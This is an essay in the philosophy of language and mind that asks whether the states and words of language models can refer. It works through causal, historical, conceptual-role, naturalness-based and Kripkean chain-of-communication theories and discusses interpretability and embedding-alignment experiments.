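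If two or more kinds are nearly tied for the highest success rate, well ahead of the rest, the symbol refers to all of them, as "jade" does to two minerals. Suppose that *R* is the frog's only response to small insects. Flies, bees and beetles then all have success rates close to 100%, and so does lead, if the frog has encountered it only as a flying pellet. *R* therefore refers to all of them, and the disjunction problem returns. Rupert would not regard this as a counterexample, because he doubts that frogs are a good guide to human representation. People usually deliberate between perceiving something and acting on it, whereas a frog may snap without deliberating. But his theory then offers little help in explaining what the frog's *R* refers to.

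Rupert's tie rule gives a definite answer to Dennett's question about "glug", at least if we apply it to the mental symbol behind the word. Methane has always caused the symbol, and so has gaseous hydrocarbon, because the tribe has met no gaseous hydrocarbon except methane. The two kinds tie, so the extension includes both, and the tribe is right to call acetylene "glug". It is less clear whether this is a fact about what the tribe means or just an effect of the rule.

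Rupert and Millikan differ most clearly over someone who moves from Earth to Twin Earth without knowing it. XYZ now causes the person's symbol WATER every time, a success rate of 100%, so on Rupert's account WATER comes to refer to both liquids. This could happen with the first glass, though it might take longer if rates are compared by standards of statistical significance, as Rupert suggests. For Millikan, applying WATER to the first glass is a mistake because the person acquired the ability on Earth. Putnam's argument about "water" favours Millikan, but it concerned speakers who would take back calling XYZ "water". Rupert's verdict is less strange for a symbol whose owner would never take back such a use.

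Rupert tries to avoid traditional intensions, but says that the success rate function "could be seen as an intension". The function takes a kind, a person, a symbol and a time, and gives a number. Together with the rule that the symbol refers to the kind with the highest number, it assigns an extension for any history of encounters. Like Millikan's function, it describes how reference depends on the world without requiring the person to grasp a condition.

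### Swampman

Donald Davidson described the best-known objection to theories that rely on history, in which lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces Swampman, an exact physical duplicate of a human being. As Landau and Keren (2026) explain in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Swampman behaves just as a person would, but no part of him has evolved or learned to do anything. If content depends on a history of selection or learning, his states have no content. A frog created the same way would catch flies as well as any other frog, but on these theories its signal would not be about food, and swallowing a pellet would not be a mistake.

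The objection affects some theories more than others. Fodor's formula concerns what would cause a symbol to be used, so a duplicate could have contents from the start. Rupert's success rates would all be zero at first, because nothing has yet caused Swampman to use a symbol.

Defenders of historical theories can accept the result and deny that it refutes them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, these theories are usually meant to discover the real nature of mental states. Someone who takes XYZ for water is wrong about its nature, and someone who takes Swampman for a thinker might be wrong in the same way. The comparison shows that a strong intuition can be wrong, but not that this one is. Chemistry gives us reasons to distinguish water from XYZ, but a psychologist who knew nothing of the lightning would predict Swampman's behaviour equally well by attributing beliefs to him.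 Defenders therefore have to explain what the missing history would add.

Shea makes the result easier to accept by requiring less history. Swampman has no settled contents at first, but he can acquire them by interacting with his surroundings and learning from feedback. The swamp frog might acquire them by catching food that keeps it alive, since an outcome can also be stabilised by helping the organism itself survive. Shea's account also allows artificial systems to acquire functions through training, as Landau and Keren point out. But it raises the question of when content begins, much like Fodor's question about the whistle. Shea could reply that content begins gradually, which seems more plausible for a swamp frog than for Swampman, who can apparently work out a sum from the start.

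Dennett has less need to decide. A machine that arrived in Panama by accident would be physically identical to one that the Panamanian government had ordered, and people could soon put it to the same use. He argues that what a thing does well is often a better guide to its function than how it came to be designed. An interpreter could therefore treat Swampman's states as meaningful almost at once. The drawback is that there may be no further fact that makes the interpretation correct.

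The problem also arises in ordinary evolution, because some animal must be the first to have each new trait. Dennett cites Elliott Sober's discussion of the first *Stegosaurus* with cooling fins on its back, which we are to suppose came from a mutation. Sober is inclined to deny that the fins were an adaptation in that animal but to accept that they were in its descendants. If we treat representations in the same way, the first frog with a new kind of detector has a signal that refers to nothing, while an identical signal in its descendants refers to food. Anyone who finds this unacceptable has to explain the signal's content by what the frog is like now, which could include how its internal states are related to one another.

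## Whether internal relations alone can single out a referent

A frog that came into being by chance would have no history, but its internal states would still affect one another. According to conceptual role semantics, a state has its content because of its relations to other states, such as which states lead to it in reasoning and which follow from it. This view requires neither a community nor ancestors. It also seems to suit a network that has processed only text, which has many related internal states but has never encountered the things the text is about.

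### Conceptual roles

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, take an example from the philosopher Ned Block. The equation *f = ma* relates force, mass and acceleration to one another without defining any of them, and people can understand it without knowing much about what forces ultimately are. Everyday concepts may work similarly. A country could make its postage stamps out of clear glass, and intelligent ants could use pheromones as stamps. These would all be stamps because of their role. Someone pays for a stamp and attaches it to a letter so that the letter will be delivered.

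Piantadosi and Hill reply to Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who imagine an octopus that eavesdrops on two people's messages and learns to use their words correctly. It knows which words go with "coconut", but it could not pick out a coconut. Piantadosi and Hill answer that the octopus has some parts of the concept's role but lacks others, such as what coconuts look like. They think a model can learn conceptual roles from text because people's concepts produced the text, much as we can work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements. On this view, a model's architecture and training data do not settle what its states mean, so we have to examine how the states relate to one another.

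*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists this among the main replies to sceptics about meaning in language models. It is a good reply to someone who thinks meaning always requires a referent, because "perpetual motion machine" is meaningful even though no such machines exist. But Piantadosi and Hill also make the much stronger suggestion that having the right relations between concepts allows a person to determine what a word refers to.

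One of their own examples shows the difficulty. They say a symbol AND means conjunction only if it combines with TRUE and FALSE in the right way. Suppose a system has two values, *p* and *q*, and a symbol ∘ that combines them, so that *p* ∘ *p* gives *p* and every other combination gives *q*. We can read ∘ as "and", with *p* as true and *q* as false. We can also read ∘ as "or", with *p* as false and *q* as true, because "or" gives false only when both parts are false. The relations among the symbols are the same on both readings. If the system acts on whatever it marks *p* and ignores whatever it marks *q*, the first reading is better, but then we are relying on more than those relations. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) makes the related point that even inferentialism, which explains meaning by rules of inference, has to ground meanings in some interaction with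 the world.

### A fox, a vole and a pond

The permutation argument extends this problem to names and predicates. Quine, Putnam and Davidson all gave versions of it, and J. R. G. Williams (2005), in *The Inscrutability of Reference*, works through the proofs. Imagine a language for talking about a fox, a vole and a pond. It has a name for each, the predicates "is alive" and "chases", and the usual logical words. Now replace each thing with another according to a rule φ:

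φ(fox) = vole, φ(vole) = pond, φ(pond) = fox.

Each name now refers to the replacement for its old referent, and each predicate applies to the replacements for the things it used to apply to.

| Expression | Original interpretation | Permuted interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Rusty" | The fox | The vole |
| "Pip" | The vole | The pond |
| "Mere" | The pond | The fox |
| "is alive" | The fox and the vole | The vole and the pond |
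| "chases" | The fox to the vole | The vole to the pond |

"Rusty is alive" was true because the fox is alive. It is still true, because "Rusty" now refers to the vole and the new extension of "is alive" includes the vole. "Mere is alive" was false and still is, because "Mere" now refers to the fox, which is not in the new extension. The same holds for every sentence of the language:

1. Let *r(n)* be the original referent of a name *n*, and let *A* be the original extension of "is alive". On the new interpretation, "*n* is alive" is true if and only if φ(*r(n)*) is among the replacements for members of *A*. Since φ never gives two things the same replacement, this is so exactly when *r(n)* belongs to *A*.
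2. The same reasoning applies to "chases", with ordered pairs in place of single things.
3. The truth value of a sentence built with "not", "and" or "or" depends only on the truth values of its parts, which have not changed.
4. On both interpretations, each of the three things has a name. "Everything is alive" is therefore true exactly when "Rusty is alive", "Pip is alive" and "Mere is alive" are all true. "Something is alive" is true exactly when at least one of them is.

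There are six ways to assign three names to three things, and all six give the same truth values if we adjust the predicates to match. J. R. G. Williams proves the result for much richer languages, including ones in which some things have no names. He also shows that a permutation can change the intensions of the words in a sentence while preserving the sentence's truth value in every possible world, and therefore its intension. So even if usage fixed the intensions of all our sentences, it could leave the intensions of individual words open. Unlike quus, which eventually gives a different answer from plus, a permuted interpretation never changes the truth value of any sentence.

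The argument fails if we begin with propositions that already contain particular objects, such as the proposition about the fox that it is alive. But then we would have to explain why the sentence expresses that proposition and not one about the vole.

The proof also applies to a network's internal states if we treat some of them as names and others as predicates. Reinterpreting the states changes nothing inside the network, so each state keeps its conceptual role. Requiring the states to represent the world accurately on the whole doesn't single out the original interpretation either, since a permuted one makes them exactly as accurate.

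We might try to rule out the permuted interpretation by adding a sentence such as "'Rusty' refers to the animal that causes people to say 'Rusty'". Putnam responds that this is just more theory, because we can reinterpret "refers" and "causes" as well. Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, replies that an interpretation has to satisfy the causal constraint itself, whatever sentences about causes we accept. A language model's training text contains many statements about what words refer to, and learning these gives the model's states richer conceptual roles. But a causal connection between a fox and one of those states would be a different kind of fact, and reinterpreting words would not change it.

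### Newman's objection

Lewis credits the mathematician M. H. A. Newman with anticipating Putnam's argument in 1928. Newman was criticising Bertrand Russell's view that perception gives us knowledge only of the structure of the physical world. He objected that if we know only the world's structure, we know almost nothing about it, because any collection of things has every structure that its size allows.

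Take three teaspoons, and let *R* be the relation that holds between the first and the second and between no others. The teaspoons under *R* now have the same structure as the fox, the vole and the pond under chasing. In general, suppose a relation *S* holds among the members of a set *A*, and *D* is any set of the same size. Pair the members of *A* with those of *D* by a one-to-one function *f*, and define

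*R* = {(*f(x)*, *f(y)*) : *S* holds between *x* and *y*}.

The relation *R* on *D* has the same structure as *S* on *A*. If all we know is that some relation with this structure holds among certain things, we know only how many of them there are. The permutation argument rearranges an ordinary interpretation, whereas Newman's construction doesn't need one. By his reasoning, any thousand objects stand in some relations with the same structure as the distances between a thousand activations.

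Newman's argument relies on treating any set of pairs as a relation. If *R* must be a relation we chose in advance, such as "longer than", three equally long teaspoons lack the required structure. Fixing the relation also rules out the permutation in the fox example. If "chases" has to apply to real chasing, only one of the six assignments of names makes all the right sentences true, since the fox chases the vole and nothing else chases anything. "Rusty" then refers to the fox. Structure can therefore single out referents once we know which relations count, but some other fact has to determine which relations those are.

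### Natural properties

Lewis adapts a proposal by G. H. Merrill about what that fact might be. He starts with what he calls global descriptivism, the theory that our words refer to whatever would make our total theory of the world come true. The permutation argument shows that far too many interpretations do this. Lewis adds that some things and classes are more eligible to be referents than others, because objective similarities and differences in nature mark their boundaries. The silver things form a more eligible class than the metal things, followed by the green things and then the grue things. (Roughly, something is grue if it is green before a certain date or blue afterwards.) On this view, the correct interpretation best balances making our theory true with assigning eligible referents.

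Philosophers call the more eligible properties natural. In the fox example, "is alive" could apply to the fox and the vole, which share a biological property, or to the vole and the pond, which share nothing comparable. Both interpretations fit every sentence equally well, but the first is better because it assigns a more natural property. Naturalness alone could not determine reference, because being an electron is among the most natural properties and we do not want every predicate to apply to electrons. Lewis also allows use to outweigh naturalness, since "grue" is a word of our language and refers to the grue things.

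J. R. G. Williams suggests a measure of eligibility that fits Lewis's remarks. A property is less eligible the longer its definition has to be when stated using only perfectly natural properties, which on Lewis's view are those of fundamental physics. The simplest theory that fits the evidence then determines reference, much as Lewis thinks it determines the laws of nature. This answers the complaint that naturalness is an arbitrary addition to the theory of reference.

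If Lewis is right, the world helps fix what a term applies to in two ways. In the first step of the two-step account, facts about which properties are natural help select the intension *I* from the many functions that fit the term's use equally well. In the second step, the world supplies the actual circumstance, which is the argument of *I*. Replacing the H₂O in the lakes with XYZ would change that argument, but it need not change which properties are natural. Naturalness does not depend on a community either, so it could help an animal's state refer as much as it helps a word. It would not settle every case. Neither "food" nor "small, dark and moving" is close to fundamental physics, so it is unclear which of the frog's rival contents naturalness favours.

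### Objections to naturalness

Some philosophers, including Bas van Fraassen, deny that there is any objective ranking of properties for Lewis to use. Others grant the ranking but doubt that it extends far enough. *Reference Magnetism Beyond the Predicate* argues that anyone who accepts natural meanings for predicates because they block Putnam's argument should accept them for logical words too. It is also doubtful that every property we can refer to has a finite definition in the language of physics. "Red" is vague, for instance, and the properties of physics presumably are not.

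J. R. G. Williams develops this last worry into a more serious problem. Suppose our total theory does not require infinitely many things to exist. We can then make the whole theory true by interpreting its names as referring to numbers and listing the numbers each predicate applies to. The description of this interpretation has a fixed length. On the ordinary interpretation, "human" applies to humans, and a definition of that property in terms of fundamental physics would be very long. Now imagine a world like ours down to the level of quarks, but where quarks consist of smaller particles, those of smaller ones, and so on for many layers. Each layer makes the definition of "human" longer but does not change the lists of numbers. With enough layers, the numerical interpretation becomes the simpler one, so people in a world that looked just like ours would be talking about numbers.

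This result would be absurd. We could avoid it by counting some properties of larger things, such as biological ones, as perfectly natural, but Lewis did not believe in such properties. A later paper, *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* (J. R. G. Williams, 2011), considers this response along with two others: taking comparative naturalness as basic, and using a "parochial" standard of eligibility. If the parochial standard depends on interpreters' own concepts, naturalness would be much less useful here, because the contents of an animal's states would depend partly on us. Natural properties at larger scales would work better for foxes and frogs, but the constraint rules out less as more properties count as natural.

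Another question is whether naturalness applies to language directly or to thought first. Lewis says it would be better to start with people's attitudes and then move to language, though he thinks this would only relocate the problem. *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning* argues that naturalness matters to Lewis's theory of meaning only through his theory of rationality. For example, someone who has seen only green emeralds would be unreasonable to expect the next one to be grue, so we should not interpret them as expecting this. On this reading, combining use with naturalness is a convenient rule of thumb, not Lewis's actual theory of meaning. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Lewis on magnetism*, asks why anyone would want the meanings of parts of sentences to be objectively natural rather than just easy for linguists to work with.

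This dispute over how to interpret Lewis also matters for representations without a language. If naturalness constrains thought first, the constraint could apply to a fox, provided the fox has expectations that are reasonable or unreasonable. The constraint is much harder to apply to a single activation or a mechanism in the visual system, since neither has beliefs that an interpreter could try to make reasonable. If we said instead that naturalness constrains all representations directly, we would give up the explanation in terms of rationality and need another reason to think that activations tend to refer to natural properties.

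### Correspondences that a system uses

Structural-correspondence theories begin with relations among internal states, as conceptual role semantics does, but they compare these with relations among things outside. A structural correspondence pairs internal vehicles with external things so that a pattern of relations among the vehicles preserves a pattern of relations among the things. In a well-known example, the vehicles are place cells, neurons in a rat's hippocampus that are each most active when the rat is in a particular place. Cells for adjacent places tend to have strong excitatory connections with each other. According to some models, the rat's brain uses these connections to plan a short route to a goal while the rat is standing still.

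Iwan Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, applies this approach to models that take in and produce only text. He agrees with most defenders of such theories that correspondence alone cannot be enough because, as Newman's argument suggests, there are far too many correspondences. The system must also exploit the correspondence, which involves two conditions.

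The first is causal sensitivity, which requires that the relations among the vehicles affect later processing. Suppose the neurons in someone's brain differ slightly in colour, and the colours happen to match a pattern in the person's surroundings. The colours do not represent the pattern, because nothing in the brain responds to them.

The second is success relevance, which requires that the system's success at its tasks depend on how closely the internal structure matches the external one. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might by chance match distances between asteroids in another galaxy. Even if the frog's brain is sensitive to the distances between its activity patterns, how well the frog catches flies doesn't depend on their match with the asteroids.

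To apply the second condition, we need to know what counts as success. Iwan Williams, following Shea, looks at the process that stabilised the system's behaviour, which for a language model is training. In pre-training, a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in existing text, and an algorithm adjusts the model when it predicts wrongly. The task is therefore to produce probable text. Many models are then trained further on human ratings of their answers. Raters prefer answers that are helpful and true, so Williams thinks these models can acquire the task of answering truthfully.

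He illustrates the difference by supposing that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it. A model that still answers "Warsaw" now fails at naming the capital but succeeds at predicting what people will write. Raters who had not heard the news would also reward "Warsaw". Because ratings depend on what raters believe, it is not clear whether training on them has stabilised giving true answers or giving answers that raters will accept.

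Iwan Williams then considers whether any language model is known to meet both conditions. He discusses several experiments:

- Abdou and colleagues found modest but statistically significant similarities between the activations that colour words produce in language models and the arrangement of the colours themselves.
- Gurnee and Tegmark used a probe, a simple classifier, to read the locations of landmarks and the dates of events off models' activations.
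- Merullo and colleagues found that some models answer questions about capital cities partly by adding a particular vector to their activations. Adding the same vector in other contexts could turn "China" into "Beijing". It had no effect in 37% of cases.
- Chen and colleagues trained a probe to estimate a city's latitude and longitude from a model's activations. They then pushed the activations away from the values that the probe associated with the city's real location, and the model became significantly worse at naming the city's country. Pushing the activations towards those values helped only slightly.

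The first two experiments show correspondences but not exploitation. Merullo's experiment provides some evidence of causal sensitivity. Chen's comes closest to testing success relevance, but Iwan Williams finds two gaps in it. The models had only been pre-trained, so the experimenters should have measured whether the answers were probable rather than correct. The experimenters also tested only the correspondence with real geography. A model might exploit a correspondence with the statistics of text, which resemble real geography because people write about real places.

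He proposes an experiment that could separate these possibilities. "Australia" may occur more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", so the pattern of words that occur together differs from the pattern of countries and capitals. Researchers could adjust a model's activations to match first one pattern and then the other, and see which change improves performance more. He concludes that a model that has contact only with text could still have content about the world, but that finding out whether any model does will take more experiments.

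This seems a fair assessment of the evidence. If a model did pass the test, though, its internal relations would single out the referents only together with its training history and facts about what makes it succeed. This is closer to Shea's theory than to pure conceptual role semantics.

### Matching any algorithm to any network

A newer result shows how much depends on which mappings we allow. Many researchers try to explain a network by showing that it carries out a simpler algorithm. They choose an alignment map, a function that transforms the network's activations so that certain parts should correspond to the algorithm's variables. They run the network on one input, replace one of those parts with the value it has for another input, and check whether the output matches the algorithm's output after the same replacement. The proportion of outputs that match is called the interchange intervention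 accuracy.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the alignment map can be as complicated as we like, any algorithm can be matched perfectly to any network, provided they meet certain conditions. There must be at most countably many possible inputs. Each layer of the network must keep different inputs distinct and be able to lead to every possible output. The network must have room for the algorithm's steps in the right order, and it must solve the same task. Roughly, a complicated enough map can identify the input from the activations and then choose activations that produce the output the algorithm requires.

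Sutter and colleagues' experiments suggest that such maps can also be found in practice. In one task, a language model reads, for example, that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and the model has to continue with "Juana". The algorithm has a variable for the order in which the names appear. They tested Pythia models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters, and only the two largest, with 160 million and 410 million, learned the task.

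With a flexible non-linear map, the researchers reached 100% accuracy on models of every size before training, when their parameters were still random. After training, they could also match the algorithm to the two smaller models, though less accurately, even though these models could not do the task. In a separate experiment with a small network that compared pairs of inputs, the most complex map reached over 80% accuracy when the network's parameters were random. By contrast, the accuracy of linear maps, which could only rotate or reflect the space of activations, rose during training in the 410-million-parameter model roughly as the model's own performance did.

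Sutter and colleagues report that the maps in their main experiments worked on new test sentences, but that accuracy was low when those sentences used names that had not occurred in training. Success with new names might therefore help to distinguish a real match from a memorised one. They also report that for one of the algorithms in the smaller experiment, even the non-linear map stayed at around 50% accuracy, apparently because it was not powerful enough.

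The dilemma in the paper's title is that linear maps may miss information that a network uses, while unrestricted maps produce a match almost everywhere. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity. Lewis has a similar difficulty in balancing fit against eligibility. But a preference for simple maps restricts how a network can encode its variables, whereas naturalness restricts what those variables could refer to. Even if we knew that a state encoded the algorithm's variable, the variable would be about the order of names only because the researchers had defined it that way.

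### Matching one model to another

Work on embeddings, the vectors that models use to encode texts, suggests a more favourable view of what structure can do. Two models usually give the same sentence quite different vectors. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless presents a method, vec2vec, that translates one model's vectors into another's without any examples of matching pairs.

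For each pair of models, the researchers took two separate sets of a million short passages and encoded one set with each model. They trained a translator to convert vectors from one model to the other through a shared space. The translated vectors had to be hard to distinguish from the other model's real ones, a vector translated there and back had to end up near where it started, and the relations between pairs of vectors had to fit the new space. The researchers tested each translation by checking whether the nearest of several thousand real vectors encoded the same text. The table gives the lowest and highest shares of correct matches. The first three rows cover pairs of text models built on different underlying networks.

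| Texts and models | Candidates | Correct matches |
|---|---|---|
| Passages like those used in training | 8,192 | 82–100% |
| Tweets | 800 | 53–100% |
| Medical records | 8,192 | 1–60% |
| Passages like those used in training, with CLIP (a model trained partly on images) as one of the pair | 8,192 | 0–72% |

In the first row, two simpler comparison methods found almost no correct matches. For one pair of models, the share of correct matches fell from 91% to about zero when Jha and colleagues dropped the requirement about relations between pairs of vectors. Dropping other parts of the method had the same effect. Training was unstable, so the researchers ran it several times and kept the best result. The method assumes both sets of texts are in the same language. A follow-up, *mini-vec2vec* (2025), aligns embedding spaces with linear transformations.

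These results show that the structure of an embedding space can be distinctive. If the spaces had been highly symmetrical, or if very different translations had met the requirements equally well, nothing would have led the translator to the right one. Newman's objection is therefore less worrying in practice, because it applies to bare structure with arbitrary relations, whereas Jha and colleagues compared two sets of vectors by the same measure of similarity, and very few translations fit well.

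However, the translation only connects one model's vectors to another's. Suppose we permute the referents of both models' states in the same way, so that each vector that was about foxes is now about voles. The translator would work just as well, because it would still pair the same vectors. And the researchers could tell which matches were correct only because they knew which text had produced each vector, which is a fact about the vectors' origin rather than the shape of either space. If we already knew what one model's states referred to, a translation could help us interpret the other's. Without that knowledge, we could not use the translation to determine what either model's states refer to, or whether they refer to anything.

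Fixing the reference of a few words could help fix many others, since tying "chases" to chasing was enough to fix all three names in the fox example. Piantadosi and Hill cite evidence that language models can align their concepts with the real world after only a few examples that connect words to things. But those examples come from outside the model, and for a model trained only on text, the most obvious source of such connections is the people who wrote the text.

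## Whether language models inherit reference from human speakers

The name "Shakespeare" already refers to Shakespeare in the text that language models learn from, because the people who wrote the text were referring to him. A model might therefore inherit connections between words and the world that earlier speakers made, without having to make them itself, as children do when they learn the names of people who died before they were born. If so, a model's words could refer even if its internal states do not.

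### How names pass between speakers

Saul Kripke gave the best-known account of such inheritance in *Naming and Necessity* (1980). He was arguing against a view he attributed to Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell, that a name refers to whoever fits the description a speaker associates with it. In the terms of the two-step account, the description would supply the name's intension.

Kripke objected that speakers often know too little for this. Someone may know only that Richard Feynman was a famous physicist, and be unable to tell him from Murray Gell-Mann, but still refer to Feynman by using his name. Speakers can also be wrong. Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, imagines Martha, who has lived in isolation for years and has never heard of Barack Obama. A conspiracy theorist tells her that Obama was not born in the United States. Everything she has heard about him is false, but when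 she asks whether he is still alive, she is asking about Obama.

Kripke's alternative has two parts.

1. Someone introduces the name, either by pointing to its bearer or by stipulating that it applies to whoever fits a certain description.
2. Other people pick up the name from earlier users, intending to use it with the same reference, and pass it on in turn.

The intention in the second part excludes some cases. If Kripke hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark, he reuses the name without keeping its reference. Kripke thought terms such as "gold" work in much the same way, with samples of the substance in place of a bearer.

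### Luke and the ants

Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, apply this account to language models. They imagine ants whose tracks in the sand happen to resemble the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". At the same moment Luke, who is taking a logic class, sends a text message with the same sentence. It was Kurt Gödel who proved this, so Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. The ants have not said anything. Their argument runs as follows:

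1. Luke's word "Peano" refers to Peano, although Luke has only read one sentence about him, and that sentence was false.
2. So Luke's word does not refer because of his knowledge, his experience or any ability to recognise Peano. It refers because Luke belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano.
3. A language model can learn from the very sentence that Luke read, which has the same history.
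4. So if the model belongs to that community in the relevant sense, its word "Peano" refers to Peano too.

A critic might say that Luke is at least right that people in Peano's time called him "Peano". Mandelkern and Linzen reply that even this belief could be false. If Peano's and Gödel's contemporaries had called both men "Georg Kreisel" and their present names had come later, Luke would still refer to Peano.

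The argument also answers Bender and Koller's claim that a model has access only to the forms of words. A word's form does not determine what it refers to, but the forms in the model's training text have histories. Neither the model nor Luke can inspect those histories.

Mandelkern and Linzen's conclusion depends on models belonging to the linguistic community, which they do not claim to have shown. They think models appear to belong, since models converse in ordinary ways. They also consider whether membership requires drawing the usual inferences, such as from "this is an elm" to "this is a tree". Models should be able to meet that requirement, because it concerns connections between words.

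Their last example is Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen for contact. He learns to write messages like "Get me out of here!" Most people would accept that Izzy can refer to Peano. The example shows that a speaker can refer to something without ever having perceived it. It is weaker evidence that models belong to the linguistic community, because Izzy is a person who wants to get out, and we may count him as a speaker for that reason.

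### The intention to keep the reference

Kripke required each new user of a name to intend to preserve its reference. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that this cannot mean intending to refer to whoever fits the user's beliefs, since Luke's belief fits Gödel. It could mean intending to use the word for whatever its history determines. Children refer successfully without being able to explain such an intention, so it would have to be implicit. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether models can have it.

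Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, replies that the argument depends on this question. On Kripke's account, the links in the chain are intentions, so a causal path from Peano to a model's output is not enough for reference. Ostertag accepts that a model's words could in principle refer if models had such intentions, or if Cappelen and Deutsch were right that reference does not require deference, but he doubts that either condition holds.

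Koch tries to explain how models could inherit reference without intentions, and assumes for the sake of argument that models have no mental states. He separates learning a name from using it later. People mostly use names automatically, so later uses keep the reference as long as the speaker doesn't intend to change it. But when someone first learns a name, something has to ensure that their use will continue the earlier use. In people this is an intention, and Koch argues that in a model it is the design, because engineers build models to apply words just as they are applied in the training text. Kripke required the intention to exclude cases like the aardvark, which Koch thinks cannot arise for a system designed this way.

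Mitchell Green objects, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning (Reply to Koch)* (2025), that models do not use words in just the same way as people, because they process vectors and cannot see a red beach ball and describe it. Koch answers, in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, that he was comparing what models and people do with names, not how they do it, and that a speaker does not have to see what a name refers to. Green proposes that words keep their usual meanings as long as they are produced in a way that is sensitive to grammar. Koch thinks this makes it too easy to use a language, since a competent speaker whose cough sounds exactly like "go" has not said "go".

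Koch's replies are convincing, but his claim about the aardvark is too strong. If a user writes that Napoleon is her aardvark and asks what to feed him, a good model will use "Napoleon" for the aardvark. The design therefore makes the model continue whichever use of a name the context suggests, here the user's, rather than tying each name to one bearer. This may be all the continuity Koch needs, since the model has still taken the name from a person who was using it to refer.

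Jessica Pepp does not require an intention for reference to be passed on. According to Millière and Buckner's *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026), Pepp argues from cases of involuntary reference and from children's use of language that mechanical repetition can pass on a reference. Lederman and Mahowald's *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) gives an example that supports Pepp. A page of a biography comes loose and blows into a faulty photocopier, which copies it by accident. The word "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to the poet. By contrast, the ants' tracks do not refer to Peano, because the ants have not copied anything.

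Emma Borg's account, which Millière and Buckner also describe, appeals to deference. Borg holds that a model's words have the content they have in the language because the model's use of them depends on the community's. On this view, the model's words can be about Peano even though the model has no "original intentionality" and so no thoughts about him. Her account is close to Pepp's if by deference she means only that the model's use depends causally on other people's, but Ostertag's doubt applies again if she means an attitude towards the community.

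Some philosophers reject inheritance. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* denies that a model's uses of names belong to human chains of communication, but allows that the model's output can be true or false. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* defends the view in its title, but accepts that readers can gain true beliefs and even knowledge from the output. So the usefulness of a model's output does not settle whether its words refer. Leighton (2026) suggests in *Do LLMs Speak?* that the answer depends on which theory of representation we adopt, in particular on whether it is enough for people to take up the words and use them.

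I think the photocopier example shows that the last link in a chain need not involve an intention. It doesn't show that every link could lack one, because the biographer meant to write about Shakespeare.

### What history leaves open

Ostertag's second objection is that a word's history does not explain its reference even when people use the word. He relies on the idea that a good explanation cites a difference between cases. Paresis, a disease, develops only in people with untreated syphilis. If John had untreated syphilis and José and Maryan did not, that explains why he developed paresis and they did not. Similarly, H₂O is part of the history of the English word "water" and XYZ is not, which helps explain why the word refers to H₂O and not XYZ. But oxygen is also part of that history, since people encountered oxygen wherever they encountered H₂O. History therefore does not explain why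 "water" refers to H₂O and not to oxygen.

We could add that speakers defer to chemists, who apply "water" to pure H₂O and not to pure oxygen. Ostertag replies that chemists' use varies with the task, as Putnam said of everyday use. Ordinary water will do for keeping a reaction warm, but perhaps not for a study of isotopes. Speakers would have to defer to the right uses, and history alone does not determine which uses are right.

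This is a serious problem for Mandelkern and Linzen's statement that natural histories ground reference, but a less serious one for the claim about models. Something makes the English word "water" refer to water and not to oxygen, even if philosophers disagree about what does. When a model inherits the word, its reference does not need to be fixed again, just as Martha does not need to fix which man "Obama" refers to.

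Baggio and Murphy reply to Mandelkern and Linzen as internalists, who explain meaning by what is in speakers' minds. On that view, a word's history cannot be enough to make it meaningful. Mandelkern and Linzen's argument has a limited range even for an externalist, because Kripke's account concerns names and terms for kinds. Koch extends his own version to any term that people introduced through examples and that applies to whatever is objectively of the same type, including "money" and "point guard" as well as "gold". "Democracy" might qualify if the first examples had enough in common, but "love" is more doubtful, and nobody introduced "if" by pointing to samples. Inheriting the reference of names would therefore not by itself make a model's sentences meaningful.

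### New sentences and new names

Lederman and Mahowald examine how far inheritance can explain a model's reference if the model has no beliefs, desires or intentions. They use "bibliotechnism" for the view that models, like libraries and printing presses, pass on content but do not create it. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", the word has basic reference, while a photocopy of it refers derivatively, because its reference comes from the original.

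Models also write sentences that nobody has written before, so copying alone cannot explain how their output gets its meaning. Lederman and Mahowald compare two simple programs. The first picks single words at random from a collection of texts. Each word it copies refers, but if it happened to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", they would not count the result as a sentence, because nothing in the original texts explains why the words came out in that order. The second program takes a sentence that a person wrote and replaces the name in it. "Barack Obama was born in 1564" is new and false but meaningful, because its grammar comes from the original. They argue that modern models reliably turn intelligible training text into intelligible output, so the models' new sentences can also inherit meaning.

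New names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked ChatGPT to choose a real historical figure, invent a new name for that person and give some facts about them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, became involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. They think the name clearly refers to Robespierre, though presumably nobody had used it for him before. A model can also write code for a new picture, then name and describe its parts, in which case the things named are new as well as the names.

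Human intentions might still fix the reference of a new name at some other point. Lederman and Mahowald consider four possibilities and find a difficulty with each.

| Whose intentions | How they might help | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| People who rate the model's answers | Their ratings align the model with human goals | Models without this training can also follow instructions to some extent |
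| The model's creators | They mean its words to have their usual meanings, as a thermometer's makers mean its numbers to be temperatures | One team could build a model to chat and another could build the same model to measure how probable sentences are, yet the output should not differ in meaning |
| The user who writes the prompt | The user intends the new name to refer to whoever the text describes | A random process might produce the same prompt |
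| The reader | Words mean what a reader would take them to mean | A reader could understand marks that the wind made in the sand equally well |

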